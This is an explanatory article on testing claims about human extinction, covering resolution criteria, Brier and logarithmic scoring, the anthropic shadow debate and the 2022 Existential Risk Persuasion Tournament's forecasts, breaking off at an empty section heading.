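# Forecasting Tournaments and Public Prediction Records for Existential Risk Claims

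## What makes a claim about human extinction testable?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers discuss causes such as nuclear war, pandemics, artificial intelligence (AI) and resource exhaustion, and informed people disagree by factors of ten to a hundred about the chance that any of them destroys humanity this century. Some researchers have tried to address that disagreement more rigorously through bets, dated public predictions and forecasting tournaments, in which many people assign probabilities to the same questions and the organisers score the answers. These methods require claims that events could count for or against, but most public statements about the end of humanity don't make such claims.

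In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", as the BBC reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Nothing that happens could prove him wrong, because "could" fits any probability above zero and he gave no date. The event he was predicting is also unclear. In the fuller quotation in Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), he went on to say that humans "would be superseded", which need not mean that they all die.

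Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, began a post on X in September 2026 in much the same way: AI "could kill all humans". But his next sentence put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The claim therefore has a deadline (September 2036), a probability, a fairly definite event, and a named person whom others can hold to it. It is still too rough to score, because "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 90%. The post also leaves open whether a plague that terrorists designed with an AI's help would count.

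Tim Harford discussed the post in the *Financial Times* two weeks later. He traced the general remedy to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had noticed how vague most expert predictions are. The remedy is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford adds that waiting "is not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die.

### Three different events

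Extinction is the narrowest of the events that people have in mind, but it still needs a more precise definition. Humanity will die out eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so the philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, restricts the term to *premature* extinction. She also excludes the case where *Homo sapiens* evolves into a successor species, which may not be a loss. This leaves the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

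Greaves finds the category of human extinction too narrow because it leaves out outcomes that could be nearly as bad. A nuclear war might leave survivors permanently living at subsistence level, a world dictatorship might become permanent, or climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can feed. The broader term "existential risk" includes these outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, restated in the review *Extinction of the human species*, covers both premature extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development.

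A global catastrophe is less severe than extinction, and the same review finds no single precise definition of it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs several of the main studies in this field, defines one as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years, as its economist Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

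Definitions vary, and RAND (2024) uses "existential risk" only for extinction. Mixing these definitions can mislead an audience. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) defined extinction as the complete loss of the species, then gave the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the coming century as its probability. Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which also includes outcomes with many survivors.

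Forecasts depend heavily on which event is chosen, even when the same people answer. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI held in 2022, the median domain expert gave catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance and extinction 6%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an outstanding short-range record, gave 9% and 1%. The gap is wider on the forecasting website Metaculus, where about 1,800 forecasters together gave extinction a 1% chance in response to *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). The site's forecast for a fall in population of at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100 was 33%. Two people who give forecasts of 30% and 1% may therefore hold the same views but be answering different questions.

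### Resolution and the clairvoyance test

Resolving a question means deciding its outcome by criteria fixed in advance. Metaculus holds that everyone should understand, before and after the event, which outcomes count. Ordinary questions fail this standard surprisingly often. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo is a driverless-taxi company, and "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which may come months apart.

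Forecasters can catch such faults with a thought experiment called the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the whole future, but not read minds, could answer it without asking what its author meant. She would have to ask about nearly everything in Hawking's sentence, and she would still have a question or two about "Will humans go extinct before 2100?" For example, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money, discussed whether humanity would be extinct if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers. Under that market's criteria it would be, because they specified biological humans.

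A common way to make the claim testable is to replace the word "extinction" with a population threshold. The XPT defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, so not everyone had to die. A Metaculus user, lbiii (2024), borrowed this threshold for *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, where a small group of 76 people forecast 2%. That is higher than the site's 1% forecast for extinction from all causes. The gap can only come from differences between the two groups of forecasters, rounding, or a belief that a few thousand people would survive.

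A question can pass the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it, and still be useless to a human judge. Josh Rosenberg of FRI (Jhrosenberg on the Effective Altruism Forum) has described how his team tried to stay close to Ord's definition of existential catastrophe but could not find satisfying resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They settled on extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that, starting before 2100, either world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million consecutive years. A human judge would have to wait a million years to confirm this. Greaves raises the same difficulty in philosophical terms, arguing that an observer who lives through a seemingly permanent totalitarian takeover cannot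 know that it is permanent, and that if it later collapses, it was never an existential catastrophe in the sense of destroying most of the future's value.

Making a claim precise enough to test can make it less relevant to extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve quickly and cleanly may have little to do with the risk, while plainly relevant ones may take decades to resolve.

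### Scoring a probability

Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a mark. Let *q* be the probability that a forecaster stated, and let *x* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist who published it in 1950, is

$$B = (q - x)^2$$

and the logarithmic score, written here as a penalty so that lower is better for both, is

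$$L = -\ln q \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad L = -\ln(1-q) \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

(Many tournaments double the Brier score, so that it runs from 0 to 2.)

Both rules are *proper*: forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines, and the statistician Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, sets out the algebra. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*. Her expected penalty is

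$$E[B] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$
$$= p - 2pq + q^2$$
$$= p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

Her report has no effect on the first term, which comes from the randomness of the event itself. The second term is smallest, at zero, when *q* = *p*.

Other scoring rules that look just as sensible can reward dishonest forecasts. One such rule sets the penalty equal to the distance between the forecast *q* and the outcome *x*. Someone who believes the risk is 10% then has an expected penalty of 0.18 if she reports 10%, but only 0.10 if she reports 0%. Under this rule, anyone who believes a risk is small minimizes her expected penalty by reporting that it is zero.

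The two proper scoring rules, Brier and logarithmic, differ in how they score forecasts of rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998, although the second forecaster's probability was a hundred times lower. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecast of 0% would receive an infinite penalty. Because logarithmic scoring penalizes such errors so severely, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, name it as an option for questions about extreme risks.

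Now take two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben, who answer the same five questions.

| Question | Happened? | Ada | Her Brier score | Ben | His Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 70% | 0.0900 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 2 | No | 20% | 0.0400 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | No | 10% | 0.0100 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | 0.1600 | 5% | 0.9025 |
| 5 | No | 30% | 0.0900 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.078** | | **0.183** |

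Ben did better on four of the five questions but still lost clearly, because he was confident and wrong on question 4. The mean logarithmic penalties, 0.31 and 0.64, give the same ranking. Had the contest left out that question, he would have done better on every one.

A score of this kind reflects two skills, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. Ben gave four events a 5% chance and one of them happened, which suggests overconfidence, though four cases are very weak evidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Ada's discrimination is perfect in this small sample, since she gave both events that occurred a higher probability than any of the three that did not.

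A forecaster can have the first skill without the second. If she knew only that 40% of such events happen, and so gave every event a 40% chance, she would be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell the events apart. Her mean Brier score would be 0.24, worse than Ben's.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers describe discrimination as a trade-off between hits and false alarms. On their illustrative curves, which roughly follow tournament results, superforecasters who catch half of the events that will happen also raise false alarms on 16% of those that will not, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Better forecasters cannot settle how many false alarms a government should accept, because that depends on values.

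### Where tournaments came from

In the 1980s, Tetlock began asking political experts for the probabilities of future events, a few of them up to 25 years away, and then checking what happened. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that the experts were poorly calibrated. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, adopted the method for a tournament from 2011 to 2015, in which research teams competed to make the most accurate geopolitical forecasts.

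Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won IARPA's forecasting tournament. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report that over four years and more than 400 questions, its average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, the competing teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Two of the three helped run the project, but IARPA controlled the data and the scoring.

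Much of the advantage came from how the project chose its forecasters. It called the top 2% superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. In a master class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock listed what he had looked for: fluid intelligence, open-mindedness, a habit of making fine distinctions between probabilities, and a belief that forecasting skill can be improved. The project then gave extra weight to the best forecasters' recent answers and nudged the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%.

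It takes something like 100 questions to tell whether these people were skilled or lucky, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the project. Aldous shows that even 100 may not identify the best forecasters. He simulated a contest with 300 entrants whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. The best entrants all gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many middling entrants had errors that happened to move their forecasts toward the actual outcomes.

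His model assumes that entrants err independently, which he concedes is unrealistic, and the effect weakens when nobody is close to the true probabilities. Superforecasters also stayed accurate for two more years on hundreds of new questions, which would be unusual if their earlier results were luck.

For the tournament that made superforecasters famous, IARPA wanted questions of middling difficulty, about events that its question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers give an example of a question that would be too easy to be worth asking, which is whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow. The tournament therefore deliberately excluded the kind of event that matters here, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that they do not know how far superforecasters' skill extends to such events.

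### What a forecaster stands to lose

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only in people who care about their expected score, and a tournament can make them care about rank, and sometimes a prize, instead. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and whose only rival will say 90%. If she honestly says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely, whereas if she says 95%, she wins if it does. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results by modelling his competitors' entries as well as the games. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking a winner fully removes the incentive to misreport, and they propose weighted lotteries instead.

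Bettors compete for money instead of rank, and each bet needs someone to take the other side. A bet also reveals less than a stated probability does. Someone who cares only about the money and stakes $1 to win $9 if an event happens shows that she thinks its chance is above 10%, but not how far above.

People who make dated public predictions stake their reputations on them, but the public checks the results loosely. Harford recalls Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose Newtonian method did not work especially well but who prospered by advertising the predictions that came true. Nobody will award Hubinger a prize or collect a debt from him in September 2036. If everyone is still alive then, he could fairly point out that he expected to survive, since he put the risk at 11%.

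## Why can an extinction forecast not be scored like any other?

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts by penalizing low probabilities when the event happens and high probabilities when it doesn't. When the event is human extinction, nobody is left to penalize the forecasters whose probabilities were too low.

### Half of the score goes missing

With *p* for the forecaster's real belief and *q* for her report, as before, her expected Brier penalty on an ordinary question has one part for each outcome:

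$$E[B] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2.$$

Extinction removes the first part, because no one will ever apply it. All she can expect to pay is

$$(1-p)q^2,$$

which is smallest at *q* = 0 whatever she believes. The logarithmic score fares no better. Its expected penalty is normally $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, and without the first term it shrinks to $-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, which is also zero at *q* = 0 and grows as *q* rises. A rule that rewarded honesty now rewards a report of zero. For someone who believes the risk is 10%, the expected penalties are:

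| Rule | She reports 10% | She reports 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, both outcomes scored | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| Brier, only survival scored | 0.009 | 0 |
| Logarithmic, both outcomes scored | 0.325 | infinite |
| Logarithmic, only survival scored | 0.095 | 0 |

The infinite logarithmic penalty for a mistaken forecast of 0% is a good safeguard on questions about catastrophes that leave survivors, but it has no effect on extinction questions because nobody would be left to apply it.

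Changing the formula won't help either. Let *S*(*q*) be any penalty for forecasting *q* that applies only if humanity survives. The expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*S*(*q*), and the factor 1 − *p* does not change which *q* minimizes it. According to Karger and colleagues, some scholars want rules that punish underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates. Such a rule could make 5% the best answer instead of zero, but 5% would then be the best answer for every forecaster, whatever they believed. Karger and colleagues oppose skewed rules for a different reason. They want policymakers to receive unbiased forecasts and then weigh the harm from each kind of error, and they think distorting the forecasts would destroy the forecasters' credibility.

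The problem shrinks if the catastrophe is survivable. Suppose there is a chance *s* that the scoring still goes ahead afterwards. Under the Brier rule the best report is then

$$q^* = \frac{ps}{1-p+ps},$$

which is the probability of the catastrophe given that somebody does the scoring. For a forecaster who believes 10%, the best report is 9.1% if *s* is 0.9, 5.3% if *s* is 0.5, and zero if *s* is zero. Questions about the death of a tenth of humanity are therefore much easier to score than questions about the death of everyone.

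Forecasters have noticed this incentive. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, quotes a "pseudo humorous" comment about the extinction question on Metaculus. The comment advises assigning the lowest possible probability, since survivors will award the points in 2100 and otherwise "no one will be interested in the outcome". According to the post, some people probably took this seriously. In January 2025, the combined forecast on jzima's question was 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 8%. People who answered 8% were not maximising their points, but nobody can tell whether those who answered 0.1% were doing so or reporting what they believed.

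Extinction questions can also make a forecaster's overall record misleadingly good. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should answer only questions whose outcome is nearly certain, relative to her usual performance. Ada, the invented forecaster in the earlier example, had a mean penalty of 0.078 on five questions. If she also answered 0% to five extinction questions and all five resolved "no", her mean would fall to 0.039 without any gain in skill.

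### How little survival proves

Suppose forecasters ignore these incentives and report what they believe. In the XPT, the median expert gave extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. If humanity survives to 2100, how much should that count in favour of the superforecasters?

The usual measure is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one forecast than under a rival. The second group gave survival a 99% chance and the first gave it 94%, so the Bayes factor is

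$$\frac{0.99}{0.94} \approx 1.05.$$

The first group gave extinction a 6% chance and the second gave it 1%. If humanity survives, an observer who began with equal confidence in the two groups would end up only 51.3% confident in the second. Their Brier penalties would also differ little, at 0.0036 and 0.0001. Extinction would favour the first group by 6 to 1, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

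On ordinary questions a small Bayes factor is no great obstacle, because there are many questions. Bayes factors from independent cases multiply, so their logarithms add, and it is possible to work out how many cases someone would need on average to reach a given standard of proof. Take 20 to 1 as the standard, which moves an undecided onlooker to about 95% confidence. If 6% is the true rate, the average evidence per case is

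$$0.06\ln\frac{0.06}{0.01} + 0.94\ln\frac{0.94}{0.99} \approx 0.0588,$$

and since ln 20 is about 3.00, it takes about 51 cases. If 1% is the true rate, the average evidence per case is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.06} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.94} \approx 0.0334,$$

and it takes about 90.

The second number is larger because nearly all the evidence for a low rate comes from survivals, and each survival favors the low rate by only 1.05 to 1. Even an unbroken run of survivals would have to reach 58. A single disaster favors the higher rate by 6 to 1, which cancels about 35 survivals.

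A daily weather forecaster can be scored on 90 cases in three months. A forecast of human extinction in the twenty-first century has only one case, because there is only one human civilisation to observe. Forecasting each cause of extinction separately doesn't solve this, because the causes are not independent (a great-power war could bring both nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics) and the forecasts all resolve at the same distant date.

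### Centuries of waiting

Perhaps one civilisation could supply enough evidence if it waited long enough. To see how long, it helps to restate the forecasts as hazard rates. A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the rate *f* stays constant, the chance that the event happens at some point in *T* years is

$$1-(1-f)^T.$$

An annual extinction risk of 1% compounds to 63.4% over a century, and one of 0.1% compounds to 9.5%. People who compare forecasts need to know whether a figure is annual or cumulative, and the two are easy to confuse, even in the research literature. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists a focus on cumulative risk instead of risk per period among the common errors in calculating the value of reducing existential risk.

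Suppose one forecaster claims a hazard rate of 1% a year and another claims 0.1%. Each year of survival favours the second by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1, so it takes about 331 years to reach 20 to 1. This is a relatively easy case, because the estimates differ by a factor of ten and the higher one is alarming. The XPT's 6% and 1% correspond to constant hazard rates of roughly 0.08% and 0.013% a year, counting from 2022. At those rates, it would take about 4,500 years of survival to reach 20 to 1.

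Assuming a constant rate also makes the test look easier than it is. A forecaster may expect the danger to come from a technology that nobody has built yet, and put her entire 6% in the 2070s. Survival through 2069 would then be no evidence against her forecast.

A claim with a near date and a high probability is much easier to test. The table shows the Bayes factor in favour of a rival who forecast a 1% chance, assuming everyone is alive at the deadline.

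| Stated chance of extinction by the deadline | Bayes factor for the 1% rival |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 95% | 19.8 |
| 99% | 99 |

If someone gives extinction by 2030 a 95% chance, survival past that date will nearly refute the claim. The strength of that evidence depends only on the probabilities in the two forecasts being compared, not on how soon the deadline comes. Hubinger's forecast of "more than 10%" within a decade has a fairly near deadline, but if he meant 10%, survival in 2036 will favor a forecast near zero over his by only 1.1 to 1.

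Delay also affects how people forecast. Karger and colleagues expect forecasters who must wait 10 to 20 years for a result to feel less accountable than those who hear back at once, and they cite earlier work by Tetlock in which delayed feedback was associated with bolder, more theory-driven predictions. This is part of their case for scoring forecasters against each other instead, which takes days. Long-range questions that don't involve extinction can have the same problem. A RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that researchers who forecast the arrival of AI able to do most economically valuable work still lack resolved forecasts to check their calibration against.

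### The anthropic shadow

An extinction question can only ever be resolved "no", because nobody would be left to resolve it "yes". A forecaster who gave ten separate extinction risks a 10% chance each might be perfectly calibrated, yet every record anyone could read would show that none of them happened.

This is an observation selection effect, which occurs when the thing people want to measure is connected with their being there to measure it. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives the example of ancestry. All living humans descend from an unbroken chain of parents going back to the first cells, although any particular lineage had only a tiny chance of lasting that long.

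In Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), *Anthropic Shadow*, the effect becomes an argument that the geological record makes the world look safer than it is. Their simplest model has one possible disaster, such as a supervolcanic eruption, in a period of a million years. Let *c* be the chance that the disaster happens and *s* the chance that humanity survives it. By Bayes's theorem, observers who are alive at the end should expect to find the disaster in their past with probability

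$$\frac{cs}{1-c+cs}.$$

This is also the formula for the best report under partial scoring, because both leave out the cases in which nobody is around.

In a worked example, Ćirković and colleagues set the chance of an eruption, *c*, at 0.5 and the chance that a population survives one, *s*, at 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other 500 have an eruption, and 50 of their populations survive. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50, or one in eleven, show traces of an eruption. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, 5.5 times higher. This factor grows without limit as *s* approaches zero, and they conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

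Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument to hazards whose frequency scientists estimate largely from Earth's own past, including asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and giant solar flares. It does not apply to a collision with a black hole, because astronomers can estimate that probability from surveys of the surrounding stars. They also criticise a well-known 1983 argument by the physicists Hut and Rees, who reasoned that particle accelerators were safe because cosmic rays with greater energies had bombarded the Earth and the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if the Earth had been destroyed, no one would be here to discuss it.

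*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses a method meant to avoid the anthropic shadow. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, where they had time to evolve before a catastrophe struck. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this, Tegmark and Bostrom infer with 95% confidence that such catastrophes are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average.

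### Why the shadow may not matter

Several people have disputed the idea of an anthropic shadow. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* concludes that the naive method of counting past disasters is "probably ok after all", but concedes that it might be missing something, since so many clever people believe in the shadow. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives the fullest reply, arguing that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had other evidence.

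He asks the reader to imagine Jack, who lives on Earth after a long series of eruptions that people survived, and Jill, who has watched the same history from the safety of Mars. Jill would have seen an eruption that killed everyone on Earth, so her record has no shadow and she can estimate the eruption rate by counting. But Jack knows everything about Earth's history that Jill knows. They differ only in that each knows which of the two they are, and this has no bearing on volcanoes, so Jack can estimate the rate by counting too.

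The factor of 5.5 is a correct answer to a different question. If the true chance of an eruption is one in two, survivors should expect to see eruptions in only one period out of eleven. But survivors who see that rate can't infer that the true chance is one in two, because a world that dangerous would probably have killed them. A record of eleven periods with one eruption is enough to show this, with the chance of surviving each eruption still at 0.1.

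| Evidence | Chance of eruption it favours | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| People survived all eleven periods | 1 in 11 | 281 |
| Given that they survived, there was one eruption | 1 in 2 | 3.9 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | 72 |

The shadow argument uses only the middle row. Thomas accepts that row, but the evidence in the top row outweighs it, and the simple count is right. He finds the same omission in Tegmark and Bostrom's work. If they had just used the fact that no catastrophe had struck in 13.7 billion years, they would have got a stricter limit of 4.5 billion years between events.

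Thomas admits that his analysis relies on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, and that rival theories of self-locating belief could give a different result. *A Pin and a Balloon* still defends the anthropic shadow, and argues that the Earth's climate may have stayed habitable by luck and may be easier to tip into a lethal state than its history suggests. But Thomas's case is stronger on the toy model that Ćirković and colleagues proposed, because their correction leaves out evidence that everyone agrees they have.

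If he is right, a clean record is as strong as evidence as it seems, and its strength depends on its length. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall found in 2019 that surviving this long is about a million times more likely at a natural extinction rate of 1 in 100 million a year than at one of 7 in 100,000, and Thomas argues that their figure needs no correction for the shadow. Natural hazards alone are therefore very unlikely to cause human extinction this century. The record for human inventions is far shorter. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and surviving that long without a nuclear extinction is only about twice as likely at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year as at one of 1%.

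### What near misses can add

The record contains none of these disasters, so people look for events that almost became disasters. Ćirković and colleagues treat the Toba supereruption in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago, as perhaps the only natural example, because it may have cut the human population to about 1,000. Many human-caused examples come from the Cold War, when false alarms and confrontations could have led to nuclear war.

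Near misses help because the annual chance of catastrophe is roughly the number of dangerous incidents a year multiplied by the chance that an incident leads to one. Historians can count the incidents that governments have disclosed, but the chance that an incident would have escalated is a judgement about something that didn't happen. Ten serious incidents in 80 years would imply an annual risk of war of about 0.25% if each had a 2% chance of leading to war, and about 3% if each had a 25% chance.

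Survival provides some check on the second number. *Nuclear war anthropics*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a speaker called Julia who would have put about a 25% chance of nuclear war on many of the Cold War incidents, until she noticed that the numbers "add up" and began to doubt her ability to judge them. Her doubt was justified, because with ten incidents at 25% each, the chance of getting through all of them is 5.6%, compared with 82% at 2% each. The peaceful outcome favours the lower estimate by about 14 to 1, which is much stronger evidence than 80 uneventful years could provide.

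A long list of near misses can therefore support opposite conclusions. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* argues that past close calls should make people take nuclear catastrophe more seriously, and that humanity's survival since 1945 is misleading. Others reply that so many incidents without a war suggest that they were not very close. Both can be partly right, because someone who learns of more incidents than she expected should raise her estimate of how often they happen and lower her estimate of how dangerous each one is. Which change is larger depends on what she believed before.

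The anthropic shadow does little to support the first side, even if Thomas is wrong about it. As a participant in *nuclear war anthropics* points out, a nuclear war would probably leave many people alive. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues implies that we underestimate the chance of war by a factor of about 1.06, compared with 5.5 for their supervolcano (keeping the chance of the disaster itself at one in two). If war had been likely at every close call, most observers would probably be living after a nuclear war, though the same participant notes the opposing argument that a world without a war has many more people in it to be observers.

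### An uneven contest

The same evidence affects the two sides of the extinction debate very differently. A sceptic who gives extinction by 2100 a 0.01% chance is badly mistaken if the true chance is 10%. But he still has a 90% chance of looking right in 2100, and if extinction does happen, no one will be left to see his mistake.

Only extinction could vindicate a forecaster who gives it a 10% chance, and nobody would be left to acknowledge it. If humanity survives, she will have to explain why, and many people will treat survival as a refutation, although her forecast gave it a 90% chance. Survival counts against her by a ratio of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11 to 1, even compared with a rival who said zero.

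That small number also protects her. She could announce a 10% risk of extinction for the coming decade and repeat the forecast every decade. After five decades without an extinction, the evidence against her would be about 1.7 to 1, and she could correctly say that she had always thought survival more likely than not.

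## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament find?

In 2022 FRI used the XPT to test whether informed people with very different extinction forecasts would move closer together if they argued, which it could observe within months. Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger had applied for funding in the summer of 2021. Toby Ord had recently published his estimates in *The Precipice*, and COVID-19 had made one kind of catastrophe much easier to imagine. Karger told 80,000 Hours that they had looked for a systematic survey of what large numbers of people thought about such risks and hadn't found one. The XPT produced that survey, but few participants changed their minds.

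### Recruitment, teams and payments

*Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, an early sign-up form from Phil Tetlock's research team, invited people to compete on the accuracy of their forecasts and the persuasiveness of their reasons. The organisers wrote to specialists in universities, industry and think tanks and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts used publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third person settled their disagreements. 169 people took part, 80 to 89 in each group. AI specialists outnumbered climate specialists because more questions were about AI, and there were only about ten nuclear specialists.

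Participants first gave probabilities and written reasons without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams, with superforecasters and experts kept separate and experts from all the fields mixed together, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) combined these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, according to FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By then they had written more than five million words of explanation.

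All participants had to forecast extinction and catastrophe from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. FRI also gave each participant a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and some people answered all 45. Writing the definitions took about six months. The definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe was three pages long, because earlier surveys had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

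FRI set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accurate short-range forecasts, using a proper scoring rule. This would not work for forecasts about 2100, since few people would care about earning $10 then. For the long-range questions, FRI instead paid participants to predict what superforecasters and experts would say, a form of reciprocal scoring. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

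Participants gave the headline figures, their own probabilities of extinction, separately from these paid tasks and for no reward. A bonus for survivors would have given them an incentive to report zero. Without a reward, however, only interest and conscience encouraged them to think hard about the difference between 0.1% and 1%. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the tournament on his blog Astral Codex Ten, thought this acceptable because, in his view, people with good records can give honest impressions when they have no incentive either way.

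### The forecasts for 2100

The table shows the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. The all-cause rows use all the experts, while the AI and nuclear rows use only specialists in the relevant field.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
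| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. That comparison uses percentage points. Their extinction estimates differed by 2.6 points for AI and about 0.5 for nuclear war, but the ratio between the two groups' estimates was almost the same for both risks.

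Karger thinks the right measure depends on how the forecast will be used. An analyst who multiplies the probability of extinction by the harm it would cause will get an answer about eight times larger with the AI specialists' figure than with the superforecasters', even though both figures are small. But a government that wanted to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5% would care about the difference in percentage points, because the specialists' 12% is over that limit and the superforecasters' 2% is under it.

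The last row is evidence against explaining the other rows by a tendency of experts to exaggerate every small probability, since they should then have exaggerated this one too. Both groups' answer also fits the long human record. It implies a hazard rate of about 1 in 2 million a year, at which *Homo sapiens* would have had roughly a 90% chance of lasting until now. But forecasters can look up how often asteroids hit the Earth, so the two groups may agree only because they found the same statistics.

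The result for natural pandemics was similar. On a question that set a lower death threshold than the tournament's catastrophe questions, experts put the chance of a major natural pandemic by 2100 at 8%, and superforecasters put it at 4%. Alexander estimated the historical base rate for the period at about 20%, but thought a lower forecast was reasonable because medicine has improved. In his reading, the two groups diverged only on events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover.

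The median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens, according to a forum post that the researcher Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI, and a 0.01% chance of extinction. By these forecasts, nuclear war is about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Ord, by contrast, rates engineered pandemics as about thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. The broader scope of his figures can't easily explain a reversal that large.

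The exact figures deserve little weight. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and non-human causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. The gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because the median forecaster differs from question to question and some forecasters may have allowed for dangers that nobody listed. But the medians don't describe one coherent set of beliefs. The confidence intervals can also mislead, because they measure how precisely FRI estimated the group's median, not how unsure each forecaster was. For the superforecasters' total extinction risk, the upper limit is only about twice the lower one.

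### What they disagreed about

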